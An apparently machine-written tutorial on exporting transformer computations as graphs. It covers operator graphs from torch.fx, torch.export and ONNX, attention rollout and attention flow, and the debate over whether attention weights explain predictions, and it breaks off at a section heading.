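# Exporting a transformer's computation as a graph: how circuit diagrams are made, read and checked

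## What it means to draw a transformer's computation as a graph

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a score to every token that might come next. It computes these scores through a long series of multiplications and additions. A computational graph represents that series with nodes, which stand for steps or quantities in the computation, and edges, which are arrows showing what feeds into what. Once a program has saved the graph to a file, other programs can draw it, search it or cut it down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, use these graphs to find out which parts of a model passed information to which other parts when it produced a given answer.

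A transformer has no single correct graph. The same run can be drawn with a dozen nodes or with millions of edges, depending on what the person drawing it counts as a node and what they use an edge to measure.

### One token's path through the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic describes its own graph-making method, uses the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The likely next word is "Sally". We will assume that each word is one token and follow the last token, the second "Aunt".

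A lookup table turns the token into a vector, its embedding: a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If a(ℓ) is what the attention heads of layer ℓ add, and m(ℓ) what its MLP adds, then

r(ℓ) = r(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ), with r(0) the embedding.

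*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. A layer's output stays in the stream for any later layer to use, unless a layer in between adds its negative.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. Each layer has several, working in parallel. The output of one head at position i is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

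h(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j), summed over j ≤ i,

where x(j) is the stream at position j and the attention weights A(i, j) add up to 1. Two separate mechanisms are at work in this formula. The query-key part, or QK, compares the vector at position i with the vectors before it and so sets the weights A: it determines where the head looks. The output-value part, or OV, is the fixed matrix W_OV, and it determines what the head copies from there. In the example, an earlier head has already added to the stream at "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came just before. A later head, of a type known as an induction head, can then match the second "Aunt" against that information (QK) and copy "Sally" to the last position (OV). Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect of a mechanism that needs two steps.

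The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activation of one neuron. Every neuron also has a fixed output vector, and the layer adds all of these vectors to the stream, each scaled by its neuron's activation. A neuron thus detects some pattern in the stream and adds its output vector when the pattern is present. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

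After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector at "Aunt" into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The stream is a sum and the last matrix is linear, so the logit of "Sally" is itself a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. (This holds if one treats as constant the factor by which the model rescales the stream before reading it, a step called normalisation.) Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take the expansion a step further. They reduce a transformer to two layers with one OV matrix each, W1 and W2, and a final matrix U, and multiply everything out:

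f(x) = xU + xW1U + xW2U + xW1W2U.

Each term is a route from input to output that goes straight down the stream, through one layer only, or through both layers. With ten such layers there would be 1,024 routes. A graph represents all of them with ten nodes and the arrows between them, which is the practical reason for using one.

### Nodes, edges and the adjacency matrix

These graphs are directed, meaning every edge runs from a source to a target, and acyclic, meaning no path along the edges returns to its starting point. A single run of a transformer has this shape because later layers take input from earlier ones, never the reverse. Most graphs also give each edge a weight, a number for the strength of the connection.

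A computer can store the graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node. The small example below has invented numbers and uses the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which Ameisen and colleagues also study. T is the token "Jordan", M is an internal node that responds to Michael Jordan, B is an internal node that responds to basketball, and L is the logit for "basketball". Columns are sources and rows are targets.

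| to ↓ from → | T | M | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

Row L breaks the logit of 3.5 into 0.5 that came directly from M and 3 that came through B. Column M lists everything that M fed into. All the non-zero entries lie below the diagonal, and one can order the nodes of any acyclic graph to make this so. Some software swaps rows and columns, so if a file does not state its convention, a reader may read every arrow backwards.

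In this small example, an edge's weight is the activation of its source times a fixed connection strength. M has an activation of 2 and its connection to B has a strength of 0.75, so the edge from M to B has a weight of 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues define edge weights the same way.

A circuit is a subgraph that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds two conventions that are now common. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes, and both nodes and edges may change with the input.

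### Features and superposition

M and B in the miniature are features. A feature is a learned direction or unit in the model's activations that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three possible definitions without committing to any. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons and heads, which are coordinates of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A graph of features therefore involves a good deal of interpretation even before anyone draws its edges.

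Neurons are the more obvious choice for the graph's nodes because they are already part of the model, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 in short phrases. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Both models are old, and a better model might write better descriptions, but others who tried to label neurons with simple concepts had similar results.

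The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of storing three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart, and projecting onto a colour's direction gives its reading. If only red is present, red reads 1 and the other two read −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero removes this error. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only when colours rarely occur together.

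Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained a model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the model kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the model stored more than two, with some interference between them. A purely linear model never stored more than two. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in networks far smaller than any language model, but not how much of the polysemanticity in a real model it accounts for.

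For some years this reasoning favoured graphs built from learned features over graphs built from neurons. Two papers from 2026 weaken the case for features. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (the choice between "The parents are" and "The parent is") and found that about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost entirely. That is about as compact as circuits made of learned features, though agreement is a narrow grammatical task. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret over their whole range. In late layers, around half of all feature activity came from features that nearly duplicated a single neuron. Learned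 features were still clearly better for fine-grained concepts. For particular two-word phrases, the best-matching feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neurons now look like a reasonable choice of node for late layers, but a poorer one for early layers or very specific concepts.

### The choices behind an exported graph

Besides neurons and features, a node can be a program operation, a token position or a whole attention head, and coarser nodes hide whatever happens inside them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), an early paper on finding circuits by algorithm, used attention heads as nodes and, to save time, did not separate token positions. Heimersheim and Janiak had earlier analysed one of the same behaviours by hand, position by position, and found that one head did different jobs at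 two positions. The automatic graph showed that head as a single node, so readers could not have recovered the two jobs from it.

Edges can also mean several things. At the least, an edge records that one step's output is another step's input. It can also carry an attention weight, which is easy to obtain but, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, ignores the size of the vectors that the head moves. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes more than a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 1. An edge can carry a direct linear effect, as in the miniature, where a negative number means that the source lowered the target's value. Or it can record how the output changes when researchers alter what passes along the edge. Two graphs with identical nodes can differ in which edges appear important because their edges measure different things.

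A graph may describe one prompt or the model in general. In the miniature, the edge of 1.5 applies to one prompt. A prompt that drove M to 4 would double the edge but leave the connection strength at 0.75, because that strength is a property of the model. Model-wide graphs are harder to read because millions of features share one stream, so nearly all of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games and found many that made no apparent sense. Weighting each connection by how often both features were active filtered out much of the noise. This weighting also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably silences another is never active alongside it. Many researchers compromise by averaging over a set of prompts, as Arora and colleagues did with 300 pairs of sentences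 for each type of agreement.

The maker of a graph also chooses what to hold fixed. A logit splits cleanly into contributions, as in row L, only if every step between the nodes is linear, but computing attention weights and normalising are nonlinear steps. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues proposed running the model once to record the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen as constants. This makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens in a model made only of attention layers. For full language models, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the normalisation factors and replace the MLPs with transcoders, while Arora and colleagues keep the neurons and freeze part of each neuron's nonlinear function.

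When attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues' graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku had edges from "Sally" to the logit for "Sally", but it did not show why the model had attended to that word. It included the OV part of the computation but not the QK part. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but not to anything that would explain how the model had picked out 1945. They report that this gap makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

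Most exported graphs of transformers fall into four kinds, according to how their makers settle these choices.

| Kind of graph | Node | Edge | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator graph | One program operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax | The array of numbers that passes from one operation to the next | Which operations the program runs, and in what order |
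| Attention graph or information-flow graph | A token position at a given layer | An attention weight; in an information-flow graph, an estimated contribution that also counts the residual stream and the MLPs | Which earlier words fed into a prediction, and at which layers |
| Component graph | A whole attention head or MLP layer | The output of one component as input to another, usually with a score for how much the behaviour depends on it | Which heads and MLP layers a behaviour relies on |
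| Attribution graph | An active feature, an input token, an output logit, or an error node for what the features fail to reproduce | The direct linear effect of one node on another, on one prompt | Which recognisable concepts led to this output on this prompt |

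## Exporting the program's own graph of operations

An operator graph involves less interpretation than any other graph of a transformer, because its nodes are steps that the program runs. Most language models are Python programs that use PyTorch, an open-source library for computing with tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's inputs, weights and intermediate results. Engineers have built tools that list a model's operations, for instance so that they can speed the model up or move it to other hardware, and researchers can use the same tools to get the graph.

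### Recording the operations

PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it and keeps no list of operations to save. The simplest way to get a graph is to run the model on an example input and record each operation. *Torch.fx* (Reed, DeVito and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant called symbolic tracing, which needs no example input. It runs the model's code on a proxy, an object that stands in for a tensor but contains no numbers. Whenever the code adds something to the proxy or passes it to a function, torch.fx adds a node to the graph and returns a new proxy for the result.

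PyTorch's official *torch.fx* documentation (2020) gives a small example in which a module adds a stored parameter to its input, applies a linear layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The graph has six nodes: the input, the parameter, the addition, the linear layer, the limiting step and the output. Each node lists the nodes whose results it uses, and these references are the edges. Users can print the graph as a table, turn it back into Python code or draw it with Graphviz, a general program for laying out graphs.

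What counts as one operation depends on the tool and its settings. By default, torch.fx treats PyTorch's standard layers as single nodes and records the operations inside modules that users wrote. Reed and colleagues compared three graphs of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. The torch.fx graph had 445 operations, one from an older tool that recorded an example run had 860, and one from a tool that compiled the source code had 2,614. The extra operations were mostly bookkeeping, such as constants, lists and branches that never ran. A node count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tool produced it.

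Tracing can fail when the program branches on its data. In one of PyTorch's examples, a function adds up the numbers in its input, then sets all negative numbers to zero if the total is positive and flips every sign otherwise. A proxy has no numbers to add up, so torch.fx stops with an error. A tool that records a real example would finish, but it would record only the branch that example took, and the graph would be wrong, without any warning, for inputs that take the other branch.

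Branches on fixed settings cause no error because torch.fx follows the one that applies, but they can still produce a wrong graph. For example, dropout randomly sets values to zero during training. If someone traces a model in training mode, dropout can become a permanent part of the graph. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, switching the traced model to evaluation mode does not turn dropout off, and all 15 output values are wrong.

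Transformers mostly avoid branches on data. Reed and colleagues note that one can write a transformer as a flat sequence of operations, apart from the loop that generates tokens one at a time. A particular implementation may still contain code that is hard to trace. In *Torch.fx for torch.nn.Transformer*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user reports that torch.fx fails on PyTorch's own transformer class, and another user writes three years later that it still does. Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, can also reintroduce branches on data, because the number of tokens each MLP receives depends on the text.

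### Saving the whole model to a file

torch.export is the current tool for saving a complete graph to a file. It takes the model and an example input, and runs the code on fake tensors that have a shape but no data. Because the shapes are available, it can follow a branch that depends on the length of the prompt, and it records the condition under which the graph is valid. According to PyTorch's *torch.export* guide, the result is one flat graph with the weights as inputs. Each node includes its output shape and a record of the source code it came from. A save command writes all of this, along with the values of the weights, to a .pt2 zip file.

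The exported graph leaves out some of the program's steps. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) gives the example of a function that computes x + (y + 7). If x is a tensor and y is the plain number 3, the graph contains only x + 10. The tool also fixes the shapes of the inputs by default, so a graph exported with a ten-token prompt will reject an eleven-token prompt unless the user has marked the prompt length as variable.

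torch.export stops with an error when it reaches a branch that depends on data. The programmer can then rewrite the branch with the operator torch.cond, and the graph will contain both branches. torch.compile instead splits the graph at the branch and leaves the branch to Python. *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* (thomasjpfan, 2025) shows a function with one such branch that produces two graphs. Splitting works well for speeding up a program, which is the purpose of torch.compile, but the error is more useful to a reader who wants one complete graph, because it shows which part of the code needs rewriting.

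The user can also choose how finely torch.export divides the computation. The default set has about 3,000 kinds of operation, some of which overwrite their inputs. A second setting removes the overwriting, leaving about 2,000 kinds, and a third breaks complicated operations into simpler ones, leaving about 180. A smaller set usually means a graph with more nodes, because it takes several simple operations to express a complicated one.

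A .pt2 file is mainly useful within PyTorch, whereas many other programs can read ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format. ONNX's specification requires the graph to have no cycles and its nodes to be listed in an order in which a computer could run them. Each node has an operator type, such as MatMul or Softmax, and lists its inputs and outputs by name. The file doesn't list edges separately. An edge exists wherever one node's output has the same name as another node's input. The weights are named tensors called initializers. If a model branches on data, the file can store each branch as a smaller graph inside a node.

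PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025) describes the ONNX exporter, which has used torch.export by default since PyTorch 2.9 and so fails where torch.export does. An older exporter recorded example runs and left out if-statements and loops. An ONNX file can't exceed 2 GB, so the exporter puts the weights of larger models in a separate file. Most language models today are over this limit, so anyone sharing a graph that others can run has to include both files.

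### The graph for computing gradients

PyTorch also builds its own graph during training to compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given value changed slightly. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that the autograd engine records the operations as they run on real data. The inputs are the leaves of this graph and the outputs are its roots. PyTorch then works backwards from the outputs, multiplying the effects of the individual steps. Red Hat (2026) gives the example y = x² + 3x + 1 with x = 2. The gradient is 2x + 3, which is 7, so raising x by 0.01 raises y by about 0.07.

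PyTorch can handle programs with branches because it records the operations the program runs on a given input and builds a new graph on each run. The graph leaves out any branch the program didn't take. PyTorch also saves only the intermediate values it needs to compute gradients. For example, it saves x when computing x², but saves nothing for a plain addition. The graph exists only in memory, and PyTorch normally discards the saved values after computing the gradients. Programs that only answer prompts usually turn recording off. To keep a lasting record of a run, someone has to store the values separately.

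### One attention block in an export

Suppose that a small model has a residual stream of 512 numbers per token and eight attention heads in each layer, and that someone exports it with a prompt of ten tokens. From each stream vector the program computes a query and a key, which it needs for the attention weights, and a value, which goes into the weighted sum. In a plain implementation, the block would look roughly like this in the exported graph:

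| Step | Nodes | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the stream | 1 layer norm | 10 × 512 |
| Compute queries, keys and values | 3 linear | 10 × 512 each |
| Split them into eight heads | 3 reshape, 3 transpose | 8 × 10 × 64 each |
| Compare queries with keys | 1 transpose, 1 matrix multiplication | 8 × 10 × 10 |
| Scale by 1/√64 and block later tokens | 1 multiplication, 1 addition | 8 × 10 × 10 |
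| Turn scores into attention weights | 1 softmax | 8 × 10 × 10 |
| Add up the values | 1 matrix multiplication | 8 × 10 × 64 |
| Rejoin the heads | 1 transpose, 1 reshape | 10 × 512 |
| Mix the heads' results | 1 linear | 10 × 512 |
| Add the result to the stream | 1 addition | 10 × 512 |

Nine of these 20 nodes only rearrange numbers. The last addition is the step that adds a(ℓ) to r(ℓ − 1) in the formula for the residual stream. The heads are harder to find because all eight share the same nodes, as do all ten token positions, and one can tell them apart only by their place within the tensors. The matrix W_OV, which determines what a head copies, does not appear because it is the product of two matrices that the program applies separately, one when it computes the values and the other when it mixes the heads' results. The operator graph represents the program exactly but leaves out several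 objects that researchers reason about.

### Viewing the graph

With 32 such layers, attention alone takes up 640 nodes. Netron, a free viewer for ONNX and many other file formats, draws each operation as a box and shows its settings and weights when the user clicks on it. This is convenient for checking a particular layer, but Netron draws a large model as a very long strip of nearly identical sections.

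*Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a visualizer that dealt with this problem for TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch. TensorFlow operations have names with slashes in them, like file paths. The visualizer grouped operations by these names and first showed only the outermost groups, which a user could open one at a time. It moved auxiliary nodes, such as those for logging and for updating the weights during training, to the side of the main drawing, because they connect to so many other nodes that their edges would have covered the picture. It gave groups with the same internal structure the same colour, so a user could see that a model repeated one layer many times.

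Google's Model Explorer applies the same nested grouping to current models. Li and Jin (2024) recommend it in *Model Explorer* for tasks such as finding faults after converting a model to another format. The tool can open graphs from torch.export directly, and Google claims in its *Model Explorer* post for developers that it smoothly displays graphs with tens of thousands of nodes. Google's product page lists search, a side-by-side view of two models and the option to load one's own data for each node. A researcher could use this last option to colour the nodes by values measured on a particular prompt.

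### Adding measured values

Without such measurements, an operator graph is the same for every prompt. The prompts about Aunt Sally and Michael Jordan would give identical graphs, except for the number of tokens if the export hard-coded it. The edges also don't show which paths mattered, because all layers share the residual stream, so a path leads from each layer to every later one whether or not anything important passed along it.

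Researchers therefore combine the model's structure with values from an actual run. They can attach a function called a hook to a part of the model, and PyTorch calls it with that part's output whenever the model runs. If hooks store copies of the outputs, those copies together form an activation cache. A hook can also replace the output, which is called an intervention. Researchers can also collect these values with torch.fx, which can run a recorded graph one node at a time. An example in PyTorch's documentation does this to record the shape of each result on its node, and the same loop could store the result itself.

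Ordinary PyTorch hooks attach to modules and often miss the steps inside them, such as the softmax in the table above. TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, places named hook points after the important steps. One command runs a prompt and returns the logits and a cache of intermediate values. The cache entry `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` contains the sixth layer's attention weights (counting from zero), with one table per head. Another library, nnsight, lets researchers read and change values inside the original PyTorch model, and can run their code on a remote server when the model is too large for their own computer. The graphs in the following sections all take their numbers from caches of such intermediate values.

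Caches can become very large. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about a billion attention weights, which take up 2 GB at two bytes each. A prompt ten times as long needs a hundred times as much, over 200 GB.

### Getting attention weights out of a fused kernel

To avoid this, most current software never stores the attention weights. It uses a fused kernel, a single program on the graphics processor that does the work of several operations. Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced the best-known one in *FlashAttention* (2022). Their kernel compares queries and keys in small blocks and adds each block's contribution to a running total, which it corrects along the way so that the result matches an ordinary softmax up to rounding. Each block of weights exists only briefly in the processor's fast memory, and the kernel writes out only the finished sum.

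In an export, the six nodes from comparing queries and keys to adding up values then become one, usually named `scaled_dot_product_attention`. A hook can read this node's inputs and output, but it can't read or change the attention weights. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, researchers can get access to the weights by loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, which selects the plain implementation, and running it with `output_attentions=True`. This is slower and uses more memory. A researcher who needs the weights of only a few heads can leave the fused kernel on, store its input queries and keys, and compute those weights afterwards.

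## Attention graphs and information-flow graphs

A head's attention weights form a table, with one row for each token that looks back and one column for each token it can look at. Suppose that a head works on only three tokens from the Aunt Sally prompt and has these invented weights:

| to ↓ from → | Aunt (1st) | Sally | Aunt (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt (1st) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sally | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
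| Aunt (2nd) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

We can turn the table into a graph by writing the tokens twice, in a lower row for the vectors that enter the layer and an upper row for the vectors that leave it. Every non-zero entry becomes an arrow from the lower row to the upper one. The heaviest arrow into the second "Aunt" comes from "Sally" and has a weight of 0.8. The upper row of one layer is the lower row of the next, so a model with 12 layers has 13 rows. The resulting attention graph has no cycles, even though tokens attend to themselves, because every arrow points up.

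These graphs are large. With causal attention, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token has one incoming edge, the second has two, and so on, for a total of 5,050 edges per head in a 100-token prompt. The graph for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, therefore has 727,200 edges. Softmax gives each edge a weight above zero, so none drops out by itself. Averaging the heads in each layer still leaves 60,600 edges.

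### BertViz

The first tools kept all the edges and helped people browse them. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source viewer for GPT-2 and for BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words. Its basic view lists the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and each head has its own colour. Another view shows one thumbnail per head, or 384 for the large version of BERT. A third takes a single token and breaks each of its attention weights down into the products of query and key numbers that produce it. Vig used this view to study a head whose attention faded with distance, and found that a few entries in the query and key vectors produced the pattern almost regardless of the text.

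Vig also found a head in GPT-2 that seemed to match pronouns to people. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". This may be where a gender stereotype enters the model's output, but a picture of attention weights can't establish that. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a later viewer that places a head's queries and keys in one shared space. This shows how the head generally behaves better than its weights on one sentence do.

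An arrow in BertViz connects two positions within one layer. Above the first layer, the vector at "nurse" contains information from other words, so a heavy arrow from that position may carry very little information about the word "nurse" itself. Readers have to follow the arrows through all the layers to find out which input words reached the output.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this. Both start by adding the residual stream to the graph, because a token keeps its own vector whatever it attends to. If A(ℓ) is the table of attention weights in layer ℓ, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), the new edge weights are

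B(ℓ) = 0.5 · A(ℓ) + 0.5 · I.

This gives the stream and the attention heads equal shares in every layer, which is a simplification because their vectors can have very different lengths. The formula also leaves out the MLPs.

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a vector that came from the vector below. The weights along a path multiply, and the results for different paths add up. Matrix multiplication does both at once:

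R(ℓ) = B(ℓ) · R(ℓ − 1), with R(0) = I.

Attention flow treats each attention weight as a capacity and computes the maximum flow between an input token and a chosen vector in a higher layer. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) gives two formal conditions, that no edge carries more than its capacity and that the flow into each intermediate node equals the flow out of it. A path can therefore carry no more than its lowest-capacity edge allows.

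The two methods can give quite different numbers, even on a very small graph. Take two tokens and two layers with causal attention. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. Token 2 has a raw weight of 0.8 on token 1 in the second layer. After averaging with the identity, its row is (0.4, 0.6) there, and suppose that it is (0.3, 0.7) in the first layer. Information from token 1 can reach the final vector of token 2 by two routes. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move in the second, or move in the first layer and stay at position 2 afterwards. Rollout gives

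0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The maximum flow uses the smaller weight on each route, which gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Token 2 has only one route to its own final vector, with weights of 0.7 and 0.6.

| Measured at the final vector of token 2 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in the second layer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rollout | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Maximum flow | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The rollout values add up to 1, so one can read them as shares. The flow values come from separate calculations and add up to 1.3. The two tokens' scores are also much closer under flow. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in real sentences, where the flow scores were spread over a group of important words.

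To test attention rollout and attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the third layer, the figures were −0.11, 0.51 and 0.70. They also tested a compressed version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, this time comparing the scores with gradients. The improvement nearly vanished, and no method had a correlation above 0.14 in any layer they reported.

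Their models use bidirectional attention. With causal attention, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so both methods give more weight to the start of the prompt unless one corrects for this. Flow is also slow to compute. By their estimate, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

### Whether attention weights explain anything

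Both methods assume that a larger attention weight means a larger influence. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this by changing the attention weights in trained models. Shuffling the weights often hardly changed the prediction, and a search often found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. If two very different sets of weights are compatible with the same prediction, it is hard to claim that either set explains it.

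Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand produces a combination that the model itself would not produce. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each example, which is much easier than finding one trained model that attends differently and still gives the same answers. They had not measured how much attention normally varies between trained models, so nobody could tell how unusual their alternative weights were. Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that attention can provide one of possibly several explanations.

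The reply refutes the strongest form of the claim. But the weight on an edge of an attention graph still doesn't measure how much passed along it, because it leaves out the size of the vector that the head moves. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces each attention weight α with the length ‖α · f(x)‖, where f(x) is the stream vector x after the head's OV matrix has acted on it.

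Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that many heads attend heavily to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. They found that the separator's transformed vectors were so short that it contributed little. Across its occurrences, the attention weight and the length of the vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. When a head has nothing useful to add for a given input, it probably puts its attention on the separator because its weights must still add up to 1. Vig had interpreted heavy attention to the first token in GPT-2 in a similar way.

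For most words, the correction is smaller. The correlation was −0.06 for tokens other than special tokens, commas and full stops, and in an average head the lengths varied by about 22% around their mean. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, but the attention weights showed no such pattern, which suggests that BERT limits the contribution of common words through the vectors. In a German-to-English translation model, using the lengths also gave more accurate matches between source words and their translations than using the weights.

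An attention graph that keeps only the heaviest edges is therefore likely to keep many edges from separators or first tokens, and may drop edges that carried larger vectors. Weighting edges by vector length corrects this error but ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and a long vector may have no effect on the answer if no later part of the model uses it.

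### Scoring attention edges by their effect on the answer

Gradients offer a way to take the answer into account. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output F with respect to that weight. Since gradients describe only small changes, they scaled the layer's weights up from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and averaged the gradients on the way:

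score(i, j) = A(i, j) × average of ∂F/∂A(i, j) at A/20, 2A/20, …, A.

They used these scores to build "attribution trees". They added up the scores of all heads in each layer and discarded edges with less than 40% of the layer's highest score. The token with the largest total score became the top node. The algorithm then worked down through the layers, attaching a new token whenever a remaining edge joined it to one already in the tree. Finally, it connected all these tokens to the special token that BERT uses for classification. In the tree for a favourable film review, words from the first half of the sentence joined at "has" and words from the second half at "spirit", and both groups then joined at "matched". Each token enters the tree only once, which keeps the drawing small but hides any further exchange between two tokens already in it.

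To check the scores, Hao and colleagues removed attention heads. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two highest-scoring heads in each layer, and it stayed near 97% when they kept only those two. Choosing heads by average attention weight instead made far less difference. They also inserted pairs of words joined by high-scoring edges into other inputs. In a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, inserting "with" and "math" cut its accuracy from 82.9% to 0.8% on sentence pairs where the second does follow. These are good tests of whether high-scoring heads and word pairs matter to the model, but they don't test the trees, which could still show the wrong order of steps.

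*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) adds gradients to the flow method. Its capacities can be the attention weights, the positive parts of the gradients, or the positive parts of their product, in each case averaged over heads. It also addresses the mathematical problem that attention flow can have more than one solution. In the two-token example, the largest flow from both inputs together is 1, but token 1 could supply anything from 0.4 to 0.7 of it, because the second layer's edge of 0.6 can carry some of token 1's information or none. The software would return one of these solutions more or less arbitrarily.

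Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows without limit as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's full capacity. The penalty ensures that there is exactly one best solution. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a total fairly among its contributors. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claimed this for ordinary attention flow in 2021, but the claim does not hold because ordinary attention flow does not guarantee a unique solution.

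They experimented on classifiers for five sets of texts. They hid the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. A larger fall means the method had found tokens the model relied on.

| Method | SST-2 (films) | IMDB (films) | Yelp (businesses) | Amazon (products) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
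| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow on weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow on gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow on weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best method that does not use flow | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

The combined version came first on four of the five datasets, though by tiny margins on IMDB, Amazon and AG News. On Yelp two other methods beat it, which Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute to slang and typos. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five, so the large gain that Abnar and Zuidema measured on their small model did not appear in these classifiers. All these methods were ranking input tokens, and a method can do that well even if its internal edges don't match the steps of the model's computation. The results are also for models that process text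 in both directions, whereas most current language models process it from left to right. The optimisation gets slower as the text gets longer.

### Information flow routes

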